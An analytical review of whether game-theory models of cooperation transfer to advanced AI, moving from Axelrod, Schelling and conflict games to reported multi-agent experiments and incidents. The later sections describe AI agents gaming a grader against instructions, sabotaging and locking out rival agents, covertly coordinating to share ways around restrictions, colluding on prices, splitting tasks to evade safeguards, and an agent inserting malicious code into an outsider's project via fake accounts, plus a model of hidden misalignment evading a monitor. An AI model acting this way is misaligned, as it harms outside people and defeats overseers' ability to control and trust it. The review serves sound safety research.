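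How much memorization matters also depends on the target. If researchers use LLM agents as stand-ins for people, they learn nothing new about people from a memorized answer. If the target is AI agents themselves, what they learned in training is part of how they behave, and deployed agents will have learned it too. The risk then is that agents recognize a textbook game in the experiment but wouldn't recognize anything similar in their actual work. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that relabeling the choices would prevent recognition. They suggest inventing a completely new game but acknowledge that this is difficult.

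### Hidden misalignment

A sudden change among AI agents would be especially dangerous if nobody could see it coming. In 1989, Timur Kuran used personal thresholds to explain why revolutions surprise governments. People hide their opposition until the number of others showing theirs reaches their own threshold. A simple model from 2026 applies this theory to AI. In its opening scenario, 15% of the agents are misaligned but behave well as long as the others do. For eight rounds, a monitor that counts misbehavior finds none. Then a small disturbance leads the agents with the lowest thresholds to misbehave, others follow, and within a few rounds the observed rate of misbehavior reaches 15%.

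In the model, the warning time is the number of rounds it takes for the share of hidden agents that have revealed themselves to rise from 5% to 95%. It lasts around a hundred rounds if agents are slow to learn what the others are doing, and only a handful if they learn immediately. If all the agents have the same personal threshold, there is no warning.

The complete lack of warning comes from making the agents identical. Copies of one model may be that similar, so this isn't obviously a mistake, but different tasks and histories could spread their thresholds. The thresholds also have to be low, because only 15% of the agents are misaligned, and a hidden agent that waits until 20% of the population is misbehaving will never act.

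The paper claims much less than its graphs might suggest, and describes them as illustrations that provide no evidence about real agents. No experiment yet supports its central assumption that AI agents hold back misaligned behavior until they see others reveal theirs. Vaid's agents cheated more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, but imitation explains this as well as a hidden preference does. The paper also leaves open whether real agents have sharp or fuzzy personal thresholds.

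The model supports the claim that a population of agents can show no misbehavior and still be close to showing a lot. This would be true whether the tipping point were 3% or 12%, so it doesn't depend on the numbers chosen for the model, but a forecast of how many rounds of warning a company would get depends on all of them.

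## Which features a model must share with advanced AI

A reviewer who has checked the code, the runs and the thresholds still has to judge whether the results transfer to real AI systems. Philosophers of science disagree about whether models as simple as Axelrod's can ever support that inference.

### Do simple models prove only logical possibilities?

Eckhart Arnold (2013), in *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, argues that Axelrod-style simulations prove very little. They show that an outcome follows from certain assumptions without contradiction, which he calls a logical possibility. A simulation alone can't show that the outcome is a real possibility, meaning that it could also happen outside the computer, because the conditions it needs may not exist anywhere.

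Arnold supports this with two small changes to an evolutionary simulation. In a population of seven strategies, tit for tat led after 50 generations with a 38% share. When he raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 3.5, unconditional cooperators led with the same share. In a population of ten strategies, tit for tat won, but when he added an eleventh, a variant of Downing, unconditional defectors came first.

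The second change is more serious because a single newcomer then puts defectors in the lead. After the first change, the leading strategy still cooperates, so only the advice to retaliate is in doubt.

Applying such a model requires measuring the payoffs finely enough to tell 3 from 3.5, and biologists have rarely managed to measure them at all. The best-known attempt involved sticklebacks, small fish that sometimes leave the shoal in pairs to inspect a predator. In 1987 Manfred Milinski used a mirror to give a stickleback an apparent partner. The fish stopped advancing when its partner seemed to stay behind, and Milinski concluded that it was playing tit for tat or something similar. But a fish might keep up with a partner just because approaching in company is safer. Ten years later, Milinski and a co-author left open whether the behavior was cooperative at all.

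Arnold rates Schelling's model more highly. In it, sharply segregated neighborhoods form even though everyone would accept a mixed one. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) describes how to play it with dimes and pennies on an eight-by-eight board. A coin with too few neighbors of its own type moves to the nearest empty square where it would have enough.

Researchers can look for this mechanism in real cities by asking residents what mix of neighbors would make them move. They don't need a precise answer, because the result holds under large changes in the tolerance level set for the coins and in the shape of the board. In *What's wrong with social simulations?* (2014), Arnold cites evidence that residents respond more to the mix they expect than to the current one, and he counts this as falsifying the model's main assumption. He still considers the model useful because evidence can count against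 it.

In a review of Arnold's 2008 book *Explaining Altruism*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman answered an earlier version of this argument. The book required an explanatory simulation to include every known relevant cause. Zollman replied that no science meets this standard, since physicists explain real motion with frictionless planes. Modelers leave out some causes on purpose so they can study the others in isolation.

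The book also objected that small changes to these simulations alter their results. Zollman replied that cooperation often fails in real life too, for example in rush-hour traffic, so a model in which it nearly always evolved would be suspicious. He added that simulations had inspired at least some laboratory experiments, and that showing what is possible and exploring potential causes are worthwhile even when a model can't explain a real case.

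Archie Fields III, in *Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation*, also finds Arnold's standards too strict. His counterexample is the work of Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who used ethnographic, biological and experimental evidence to build their models of cooperation. But Fields has a different objection to such models, which is that every simulated agent starts with the ability to cooperate or defect, so the models are little help in explaining how agents become cooperators.

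Zollman is right that a good model can leave out real causes. Physicists can leave out friction because they know roughly what it does and can add its effect back in. John Stuart Mill thought that social causes combine like forces in physics, but Sugden finds his argument for this inadequate. If an omitted cause can reverse an effect rather than slightly reduce it, the reviewer needs to know which causes are missing.

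### Credible worlds and independent lies

Sugden regards Schelling's board as an imaginary city that could exist, much as a realistic novel describes people who could exist, rather than as a simplified version of a real city. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia may expect it in Cleveland, because the same forces are probably at work there. Sugden thinks we can reason from an imaginary city to a real one in the same way, and with more confidence if the imaginary city is credible. For that, its assumptions should be consistent with each other and with what we know about real causes.

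Arnold objects that without evidence, we can't tell a credible world from an incredible one. This objection is especially serious for advanced AI. People can judge Schelling's coin model by their long experience of cities and neighbors, but nobody has such experience of advanced AI systems. A story about two of these systems bargaining may seem credible only because it resembles two people bargaining, and we don't know whether the systems would bargain as people do.

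Sugden's test is more useful for rejecting models than for accepting them. He distrusts a model whose agents reason perfectly in one situation and follow crude rules in another, because the modeler may have chosen the mixture to get a particular result.

Another defense relies on agreement between models. The biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that researchers study the same problem with several models, each simplified differently. If the models agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reviews the long debate that followed.

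The Volterra principle holds that killing predators and prey indiscriminately, as some pesticides do, increases the proportion of prey. It originally came from equations for whole populations, and Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman later found it in simulations of individual animals too. In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), Weisberg argues that results of this kind are confirmed to some degree even without direct evidence for them.

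Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that models may give the same result because they share an assumption, not because of anything in the world. Jaakko Kuorikoski and co-authors answer by separating two kinds of assumption. Some, such as a square grid, only make the model easier to work with. Varying these can show that the result doesn't depend on them. Others describe the supposed cause, and researchers need separate evidence for those. According to Houkes and colleagues, philosophers generally agree that robustness alone isn't evidence that a result holds in the real world.

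A researcher could build a thousand models of repeated games with different payoffs, populations and error rates, and find in nearly all of them that players cooperate more when they expect more rounds. But if every model assumes that both players will be there for the next round, this agreement is no evidence about players who can remove each other from the game.

### A rule for transfer

These arguments suggest a working rule. A conclusion transfers from a model to a target when:

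1. The reviewer has identified the mechanism that produces it in the model.
2. The mechanism is present in the target.
3. Nothing that the model omits blocks or outweighs the mechanism.

Robustness analysis is useful here mainly because varying a model's assumptions helps identify the mechanism behind its result. Finding that mechanism in advanced AI requires the kind of evidence Arnold demands. Modelers can omit real causes, as Zollman thinks they should, provided those causes don't override the result.

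The truces of the First World War are a good test of the rule. Axelrod attributes them to retaliation between units that faced each other for a long time, and the soldiers' diaries and letters contain evidence of this. But Ashworth found that truces did not form where elite troops served, which Arnold calls the most important factor in the historical account. A modeler could give elite soldiers different payoffs, but the explanation would then come from the historian rather than the model. Axelrod's conclusion applies to some ordinary units but not to the whole front.

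Nobody can look for a mechanism in AI systems that don't exist yet. Arnold allows for such cases in policy advice, since governments also have to prepare for causes that may operate in the future, but he still requires assumptions that evidence can test. For advanced AI, this means stating the conclusion conditionally: if two systems meet repeatedly, recognize each other and can harm each other about equally, retaliation can sustain cooperation between them. People who know how a planned system will work can then judge whether it meets these conditions.

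### When a defector can remove its partner

In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects must face the same partner again. In a different model, a defection could eliminate the partner and leave the defector with a lasting income.

As before, *w* is the chance of another round, and the payoffs are Axelrod's. Two players are cooperating, and one considers defecting permanently. That player would get 5 points now and *k* points in every later round, where *k* is 1 if the partner survives and retaliates by always defecting, or whatever the defector can earn alone if the partner is gone.

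- Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *w*).
- Defecting is worth 5 + *wk*/(1 − *w*).

The gain from defecting is 2 + (*k* − 3)*w*/(1 − *w*), where *w*/(1 − *w*) is the expected number of later rounds.

| Chance of another round | Expected later rounds | Gain from defecting if the partner retaliates (*k* = 1) | Gain from defecting if the partner is gone (*k* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −16 | 11 |
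| 0.99 | 99 | −196 | 101 |

A longer future makes defection less attractive in the retaliation column and more attractive in the removal column. The effect reverses at *k* = 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. If the defector can earn more than 3 on its own, no future is long enough to deter it, and following Axelrod's advice to enlarge the shadow of the future increases its incentive to defect.

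An attempt at removal may also fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability *q*, and the partner retaliates forever if it fails. With *k* = 4 after a success, the defector averages 1 + 3*q* points in later rounds, which is more than 3 only if *q* is above two thirds. If *q* is one half, the average is 2.5, and a long enough future (*w* of at least 0.8) again deters the attempt.

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't determine *k* or *q*. An AI that needed people to run its power stations might earn much less without those people, while one that could run the stations itself might earn more. A reviewer should look for evidence of how much the AI depends on people before relying on either column.

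McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, analyzed a game in which two players compete for 100 points per round and either can start a fight to eliminate the other. Each has to spend 30 points on defenses. If they split the points peacefully, each keeps 20. If either starts a fight, it destroys 30 points and a random draw picks the winner. The winner gets 40 points in that round and 100 in every later one, when it no longer needs defenses. The loser loses 30 points in that round and gets nothing afterward.

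A fighter averages 5 points in the first round, 15 less than under peace. In later rounds it averages 50, which is 30 more than under peace. Fighting therefore gives a fighter more points overall than peace if 30*w*/(1 − *w*) is greater than 15, which is true when *w* is above one third.

The 30-point advantage in later rounds is exactly what each side would otherwise spend on defenses. If defenses took 5 points per round instead, fighting would be the better choice only when *w* was above three quarters. If they took no points, fighting would never be the better choice. In this game, reducing the points needed for defense would therefore do more for peace than a longer relationship.

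McBride and Skaperdas tested the game on 72 students, with *w* set to 0, 0.5 or 0.75. The students fought significantly more often at 0.5 and 0.75 than when there was no next round. Pedro Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had used the same three values in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and found that the prospect of more rounds reduced opportunism. The same change had opposite effects depending on whether a single victory decided the later rounds.

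Other models give similar results. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) finds that conflict can become more wasteful when players value the future more. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) shows that war can be worthwhile even for well-informed, rational opponents if doing better today means doing better tomorrow. But these models all assume that doing better now brings a lasting advantage, so their agreement isn't evidence that an AI would gain one.

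### Other features to check

The table lists the features most likely to matter for advanced AI. The middle column gives the usual effect of leaving a feature out of a simulation when the target system has it.

| Feature of the target | Effect of omitting it | Small variation that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| New strategies can appear | Makes the winning strategy look safer than it is | Hold some strategies back and add them once the population has settled |
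| One side is much stronger | Overstates how well reciprocity protects the weaker side | Reduce the harm that one side can do by retaliating |
| One side can remove the other | Overstates cooperation if the survivor would do better alone | Add a move that removes the partner with a chosen probability |
| Players can leave | Can bias the result either way | Let players quit after any round and find a new partner |
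| Some encounters are final | Overstates cooperation based on retaliation | Add a recognizable last round with higher stakes |
| Players can read each other's code | Usually understates cooperation between those who can | Give each player a forecast of the other's move and vary its accuracy |
| Copies decide alike | Understates cooperation between copies | Make the two players' choices match with a chosen probability |
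| Behavior comes from training, not selection | Can bias the result either way | Keep the game but change how the agents update |

Changing a feature of a simulation is informative about advanced AI only if advanced AI might really have the new feature. In *How Models Fail* (2015), Arnold complains that modelers have often changed an existing simulation and presented the new result as a surprise. He argues that when no evidence limits the changes, it would be more surprising if the results stayed the same.

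**New strategies.** *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of test games for trained agents, can be used to check for weaknesses that a fixed set of partners would hide. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, one test partner starts by defecting and switches to tit for tat only if punished. Another does the same but makes occasional mistakes afterward, so the trained agent has to punish first and be generous later. An agent that never retaliates would fail both tests, although it might do well among cooperators. Even a varied set of partners contains only behavior that its designers thought of, so the reviewer should also ask whether anyone has tried to design a partner that defeats the agent.

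**Unequal power.** The formula for *k* also covers a partner that survives but can retaliate only weakly. Such a partner can still deter a stronger player, but only in a long relationship. If retaliation reduces the stronger player's payoff only from 3 to 2.8, the stronger player does at least as well by cooperating when *w* is at least 2/(5 − 2.8), or about 0.91. That requires a relationship that lasts 11 rounds on average, compared with two when retaliation reduces the payoff to 1.

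Power can also shift over time. The political scientist Dustin Tingley studied players who expect to bargain from a weaker position later. They have more reason to fight now, and that reason grows as the later period becomes more likely to happen. A simulation that keeps the players' strengths constant leaves out this danger, which could matter if AI systems gain power quickly.

The option to leave a partner helps defectors escape retaliation, but it also lets cooperators leave defectors. Arnold describes a model by Rudolf Schüßler in which defectors can exploit a partner and move on. Cooperators still come to dominate in this model because they stay together, so defectors mostly meet one another.

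A simple version shows when this works. Suppose 80% of a large population cooperate and quit any partner who defects, while the other 20% always defect. Every pair that includes a defector splits up after one round, chance breaks up 5% of cooperative pairs each round, and free players then pair up at random. In the long run, only about 35% of free players are cooperators. Cooperators average about 2.7 points per round and defectors about 2.4.

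If half of the cooperative pairs break up at random each round, many more cooperators are looking for partners. Defectors then average about 3.8 points and cooperators about 2.5. A reviewer applying such a model to AI agents should therefore find out how long the AI agents' partnerships last and whether they can choose their partners.

**Final encounters.** Suppose the last round has payoffs 100 times as large as usual and both players recognize it. Defecting against a cooperator then gains 200 points, and the partner cannot retaliate. Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example of a game played only once.

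In some games, players can cooperate even if they won't play again. Before the game begins, they take turns giving up some of their options, as countries do when they dismantle weapons. Each player must be able to verify one step before taking the next, and the steps must leave neither side with a reason to stop. A simulation that omits this preparation may therefore be too pessimistic about cooperation in a final encounter, though treating that encounter as an ordinary round is too optimistic.

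**Reading code.** FairBot, described earlier, must prove that its opponent will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simpler program that cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of them reaches the 1% case and cooperates. Every program in the chain then copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

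The forecast doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a partner correctly forecasts a player's move with probability *a* and copies the forecast. With Axelrod's payoffs, the player earns 3*a* on average by cooperating and 5 − 4*a* by defecting. Even in a single round, cooperating is better if *a* is above 5/7, or about 71%. But a partner could also use an accurate forecast to exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally.

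**Copies.** The same arithmetic applies if two copies of an AI choose the same move with probability *a*, but decision theories disagree about whether it is a reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory treats one copy's choice as evidence of the other's, so it recommends cooperating when *a* is above 5/7. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, so it recommends defecting, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

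According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, whether an agent behaves more like a causal or an evidential decision theorist depends on how it was trained. In a simulation with hand-written rules, the programmer chooses this behavior, so a reviewer should look for measurements of how copies of a real model behave. Cooperation between copies may be bad for people, for example if pricing programs at rival companies keep prices high.

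**Training or selection.** An evolutionary simulation rewards agents for doing better than others, while many training methods reward an agent for its own score. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make its only rival lose 3. Training on its own score discourages this, but selection between the two favors it, because the agent gains 2 points relative to its rival. A simulation based on selection would therefore exaggerate spite among agents trained on their own scores. If developers kept only the agent that beat its rival, the simulation could be accurate.

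Selection can also remove a useful trait that training could preserve. Unconditional cooperators can spread among tit-for-tat players and open the population to defectors. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) adds a reason to expect this: tit-for-tat players have to spend effort interpreting their partner's last move, which brings no benefit when there are no defectors. A developer could preserve an AI's habit of retaliating by keeping defectors in its training games, even if it rarely met any after release. Without them, training could also weaken the habit, so a reviewer needs to know which partners the AI met in training.

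## What games and incidents with real AI agents show

By watching real AI models play, a reviewer can observe whether a trained system retaliates and how often two copies of it make the same choice. We can also learn more about advanced AI from released AI systems than from simple simulated agents, although future systems may behave differently.

Language models introduce errors as players that tit for tat could not. They react to the wording of a prompt and to what they have read about the game, and they may also respond as though they are being tested, which can bias the results in either direction. A model may behave worse than usual if it treats its surroundings as a simulation in which nobody can be harmed, and better if it acts as though researchers are checking its conduct.

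### Language models in an Axelrod tournament

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven evolutionary tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs. Six began with 24 players: two copies each of ten hand-written strategies, including tit for tat, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Everyone played everyone else, and high-scoring strategies gained copies over five phases. Before each move, the models received the payoffs, the match's history and its chance of ending after each round. The prompt instructions were to maximize total score and to explain the reasoning before choosing. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions.

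A match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. By the earlier calculation, tit for tat can resist newcomers if this chance is at most one third, so cooperation can survive in the first two settings. At 75%, two cooperators expect only 4 points each per match, while a single defection against a cooperator scores 5 immediately, so defecting is better even if the other player retaliates in every later round.

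These are the shares of moves on which the newer pair of models cooperated:

| Chance of ending after each round | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Google's model behaved as the theory predicts, and its copies held 16 of the 24 places at the end of the 75% tournament. OpenAI's model cooperated most where cooperation was least advantageous, and it had no copies left by the third phase.

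Payne and Alloui-Cros call these differences "strategic fingerprints". Sampling error can't explain a gap of 94 percentage points, even though the OpenAI figure at 75% comes from only about 120 moves. But each tournament ran once, so the final populations are less certain than the playing styles.

One result may be an artifact of rounding. With a 25% chance of ending, the newer models' tournament finished exactly as it began, with two copies of every strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a balance between cooperation and exploitation, but even the strategy that chose at random kept both its copies. Their program divides each strategy's score by the average, squares the result, multiplies it by the number of copies and rounds to a whole number. A strategy with two copies therefore keeps two unless its score is more than about 12% above or 13% below the average. Recording fractional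 shares instead of whole players would show whether the stability came from rounding.

In the last tournament, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against one another, against a hand-written strategy that tries to infer its opponent's rule, and against a random player. All three models cooperated on more than 92% of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini recognized capable opponents and adjusted. A simpler explanation is that any player that reciprocates cooperation will cooperate more often when its opponents do.

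They also argue that the models could not have relied on memorized game theory, because the matches ended at random and the literature contained no games against other language models. This argument is only partly convincing. The standard textbook advice is to defect when few rounds are likely to remain, and Pedro Dal Bó had varied the chance of a match ending in experiments with human players years earlier, so Gemini could have recalled the right answer. But OpenAI's model was presumably trained on much of the same literature and did the opposite, so knowing the theory doesn't determine how a model plays.

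*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a different method, which Willis and colleagues introduced. A model writes a complete strategy in words, and a Python program then carries it out. Reviewers can read the strategy and rerun it with little compute, but it doesn't show how the model would choose in the middle of a real exchange.

### The same models in a different setup

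Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, recording 826,990 decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models played ten rounds and knew which round would be the last. Neutral letters replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect". The models played against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat.

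GPT-4o mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both studies, but its cooperation rate was only 50% in Affonso's game, compared with 87% to 96% in the tournaments above. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 28.5% in Affonso's game, compared with 77% and 85% in the tournaments where matches were likely to continue. The ending, labels, opponents and prompt wording all differed between the studies, so nobody can tell which of them caused the drop.

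Affonso's game also tests the argument that a known last round unravels cooperation. If players reason backward from the last round, they should defect throughout. The models did three different things:

- OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.
- Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated on more than half of its moves through round nine and never in round ten.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round one and still did so 57% of the time in round ten, when nobody could retaliate.

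People in similar experiments cooperate in the last round about 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that Claude may just not apply the backward reasoning. Either way, the prediction was right about one of these models, half right about another and wrong about the third.

The models were much more alike in games where players gain by making matching choices than in the prisoner's dilemma. Success rates in the matching games ranged from 62% to 85%, while cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Conclusions about how AI agents coordinate may therefore transfer between models more easily than conclusions about how they handle a temptation to defect.

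Human data cannot safely replace tests of this kind. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small open models with people, using both fixed and changing partners. No model matched the human cooperation rate in either case.

### Copies that choose alike

Many companies may run agents on the same few models, so it matters how similarly copies of a model behave. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an early version of an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time and were to build a computer game. Eighteen of them created a branch, or separate working version of the code, with the same name. At least 35% of all possible pairs of agents therefore made the same choice from a practically unlimited set of names.

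In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total rewards. Anthropic doesn't report the game's payoffs, group sizes or number of runs, so the result can support a claim that agents can fail this way, but not a claim about how often they do.

The result is still relevant to the idea that copies can cooperate because they decide alike. If two copies always make the same choice, they can only both cooperate or both defect, and both do better by cooperating. Anthropic's agents made the same choice but ended up with the worse outcome. Similarity leads to cooperation only if the copies take their similarity into account or already lean toward cooperating.

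In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to only 117 accepted jobs. Simple models of a shared resource predict this kind of overuse when each user gains by taking more, and identical agents start overusing the resource at the same time.

Anthropic's pricing experiment matches economic theory more closely. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. Theory predicts that sellers of identical goods who compete only once will undercut one another until the price falls to cost. If they compete repeatedly, the threat of a price war can keep prices high.

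Suppose *n* sellers split a profit of 1 equally each round. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit that round and gets nothing afterward. If *w* is again the chance of another round, sharing is worth 1/(*n*(1 − *w*)) to each seller and undercutting is worth 1. Sharing is at least as good when *w* is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight, so collusion should be harder to sustain in larger groups.

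When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still colluded without any direct channel, by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. This supports the theoretical point that sellers can collude without talking. It doesn't test the threshold, because Anthropic does not report how long the games lasted or how the results varied with the number of sellers.

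Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. A reviewer should therefore ask how similar the deployed agents are to one another before applying any of these results.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic also gave agents instructions that conflicted with each other's. It told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, and did not mention the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

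Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work and disguised their actions. Some episodes ended with one agent locking the others out, some with all but one giving up, and some with a truce.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some of those episodes one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. An operator who cared about damage to the shared system would need to know what happened before the truce.

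The setup is closer to McBride and Skaperdas's game, in which the winner of a fight keeps everything afterward, than to an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The agents' early use of force fits McBride and Skaperdas's game, but their truces depended on moves it leaves out: working out that the others had conflicting instructions, apologizing, and asking a human to decide.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their assigned tasks. One agent, however, looked for a test that would seem neutral but favor its own language.

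Because each episode was separate, the 120 episodes give a good estimate of how often these groups make peace in this task. They are much weaker evidence about conflicts over money or access to computers, because they are all versions of one task.

### Cheating and whistleblowing among 100 agents

According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, Google DeepMind studied how agents collaborate by giving 71 mathematical problems to a larger group of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read every accepted proof in a shared library. DeepMind told them not to cheat and that any attempt would earn no credit.

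After 57 minutes the agents had solved 37 problems. One of them then found a flaw in the automatic grader that let it pass off trivial statements as proofs. The method spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. DeepMind sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw despite the instructions | 9% |
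| Hesitated or refused at first, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never learned of the flaw | 62% |

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* gives the rate for all 100 agents in its headline, but only 38 of them knew about the flaw and could choose to exploit it. Of those 38, 14 cheated, or 37%. The rate was 94% in Vaid's experiment, where agents had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, though the models and tasks were different.

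The rules of the exercise gave agents a reason to cheat. Once an agent had submitted an accepted proof, the problem closed to everyone else, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. Some of the agents that changed their minds cited this competition, and one decided that the warning in its instructions was a bluff because it had seen others cheat without punishment. Similarly, people in Granovetter's model of riots join after enough others have joined.

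However, the people in Granovetter's model can only join in or stay out, whereas the objectors warned others, filed complaints and proposed repairs to the grader, and one organized its own boycott. Axelrod's norms model comes closer because its agents can punish defectors, but DeepMind's agents could not remove a false proof or penalize a cheater, and nobody was monitoring the complaints channel during the run.

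The outcome therefore fits the prediction that a norm collapses without punishment, but doesn't confirm it, because DeepMind did not run a comparison in which agents could challenge a proof. Even in such a comparison, 27 minutes might have been too short for objectors to act.

The four groups also show that copies of one model can behave differently. Each agent had its own mathematical persona and its own history, and much of the split depended on which agents happened to look in the library. A threshold model with 100 identical agents would not have produced this variety.

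The percentages come from one run, but The Next Web reports that the behavior recurred in independent runs. It also quotes one objecting agent that suspected the problems were there to test the agents' alignment. If many objecting agents suspected this, some of the whistleblowing may have happened because they thought they were being tested.

### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of models that had internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It also used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions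 in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

AISI later used simulations to investigate the causes. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned the model to the moment before the attack and replaced the internet with simulated responses. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of its earlier progress, so they could edit this summary to change what the model knew without changing anything else about the situation.

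They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

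Five other models also attacked in circumstances where they had said attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap depended on the question the models were asked. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed clear evidence of a gap.

Studies that describe a dilemma to a model and ask what it would do have a serious problem, because a model that cooperates in its answer may not cooperate during hours of work on a difficult task. A one-paragraph prisoner's dilemma with its payoffs listed is much more like a direct question than like that kind of work.

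Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios, each of which began after the model had failed at a hacking task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs. This rate isn't directly comparable to the nine runs out of 43, because the scenarios began at a tempting point and the two studies counted different actions.

Both kinds of test awareness complicated the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of its runs, but stated in 89% that the responses from its tools were fabricated. It might have behaved differently if it had believed they were real. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs.

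According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. The rates alone can't settle this, since they would fall under either explanation.

A low rate can also reflect a lack of skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its stated reasons for stopping were mainly practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of its task. It might have gone further in an easier scenario.

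Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions in simulations as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Their reason is that Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated during the original incident, often on grounds that did not support the conclusion. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use.

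### Did the predicted group failures occur?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, reviewed three incidents in August 2026. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes them as follows:

- OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.
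- In AISI's incident, copies of Mythos 5 in separate runs coordinated through public code repositories.
- A hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, which got around Anthropic's safeguards.

Clark reports another case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted on a little-known German wiki despite having read-only access to the internet. Researchers counted 18,000 posts, in which the agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions.

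A commenter on Santos-Lang's tournaments had argued that an intelligent AI might find actions the game's designers had not included. The agents on the wiki and the message board did that. A simulation that gives its agents no way to communicate leaves out an action that real agents have already found.

Anderson also quotes a warning from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Anderson thinks this warning and several related ones have come true, but the evidence is better for capabilities than for goals.

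In the Hugging Face attack, agents used methods that other agents had found, which may have let them succeed where they would have failed alone. The espionage campaign shows that individually harmless tasks can add up to a harmful one. But human hackers set the campaign's goal, and the Hugging Face group pursued the goal its members already had, to get the answers to their test.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that agents don't always become much more capable by working as a group. A group of 45 communicating agents found 266 software flaws, while separate agents found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text and found roughly half of its flaws in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Within the same parts of the code, the group and the separate agents found a similar number of flaws for the amount of text they processed.

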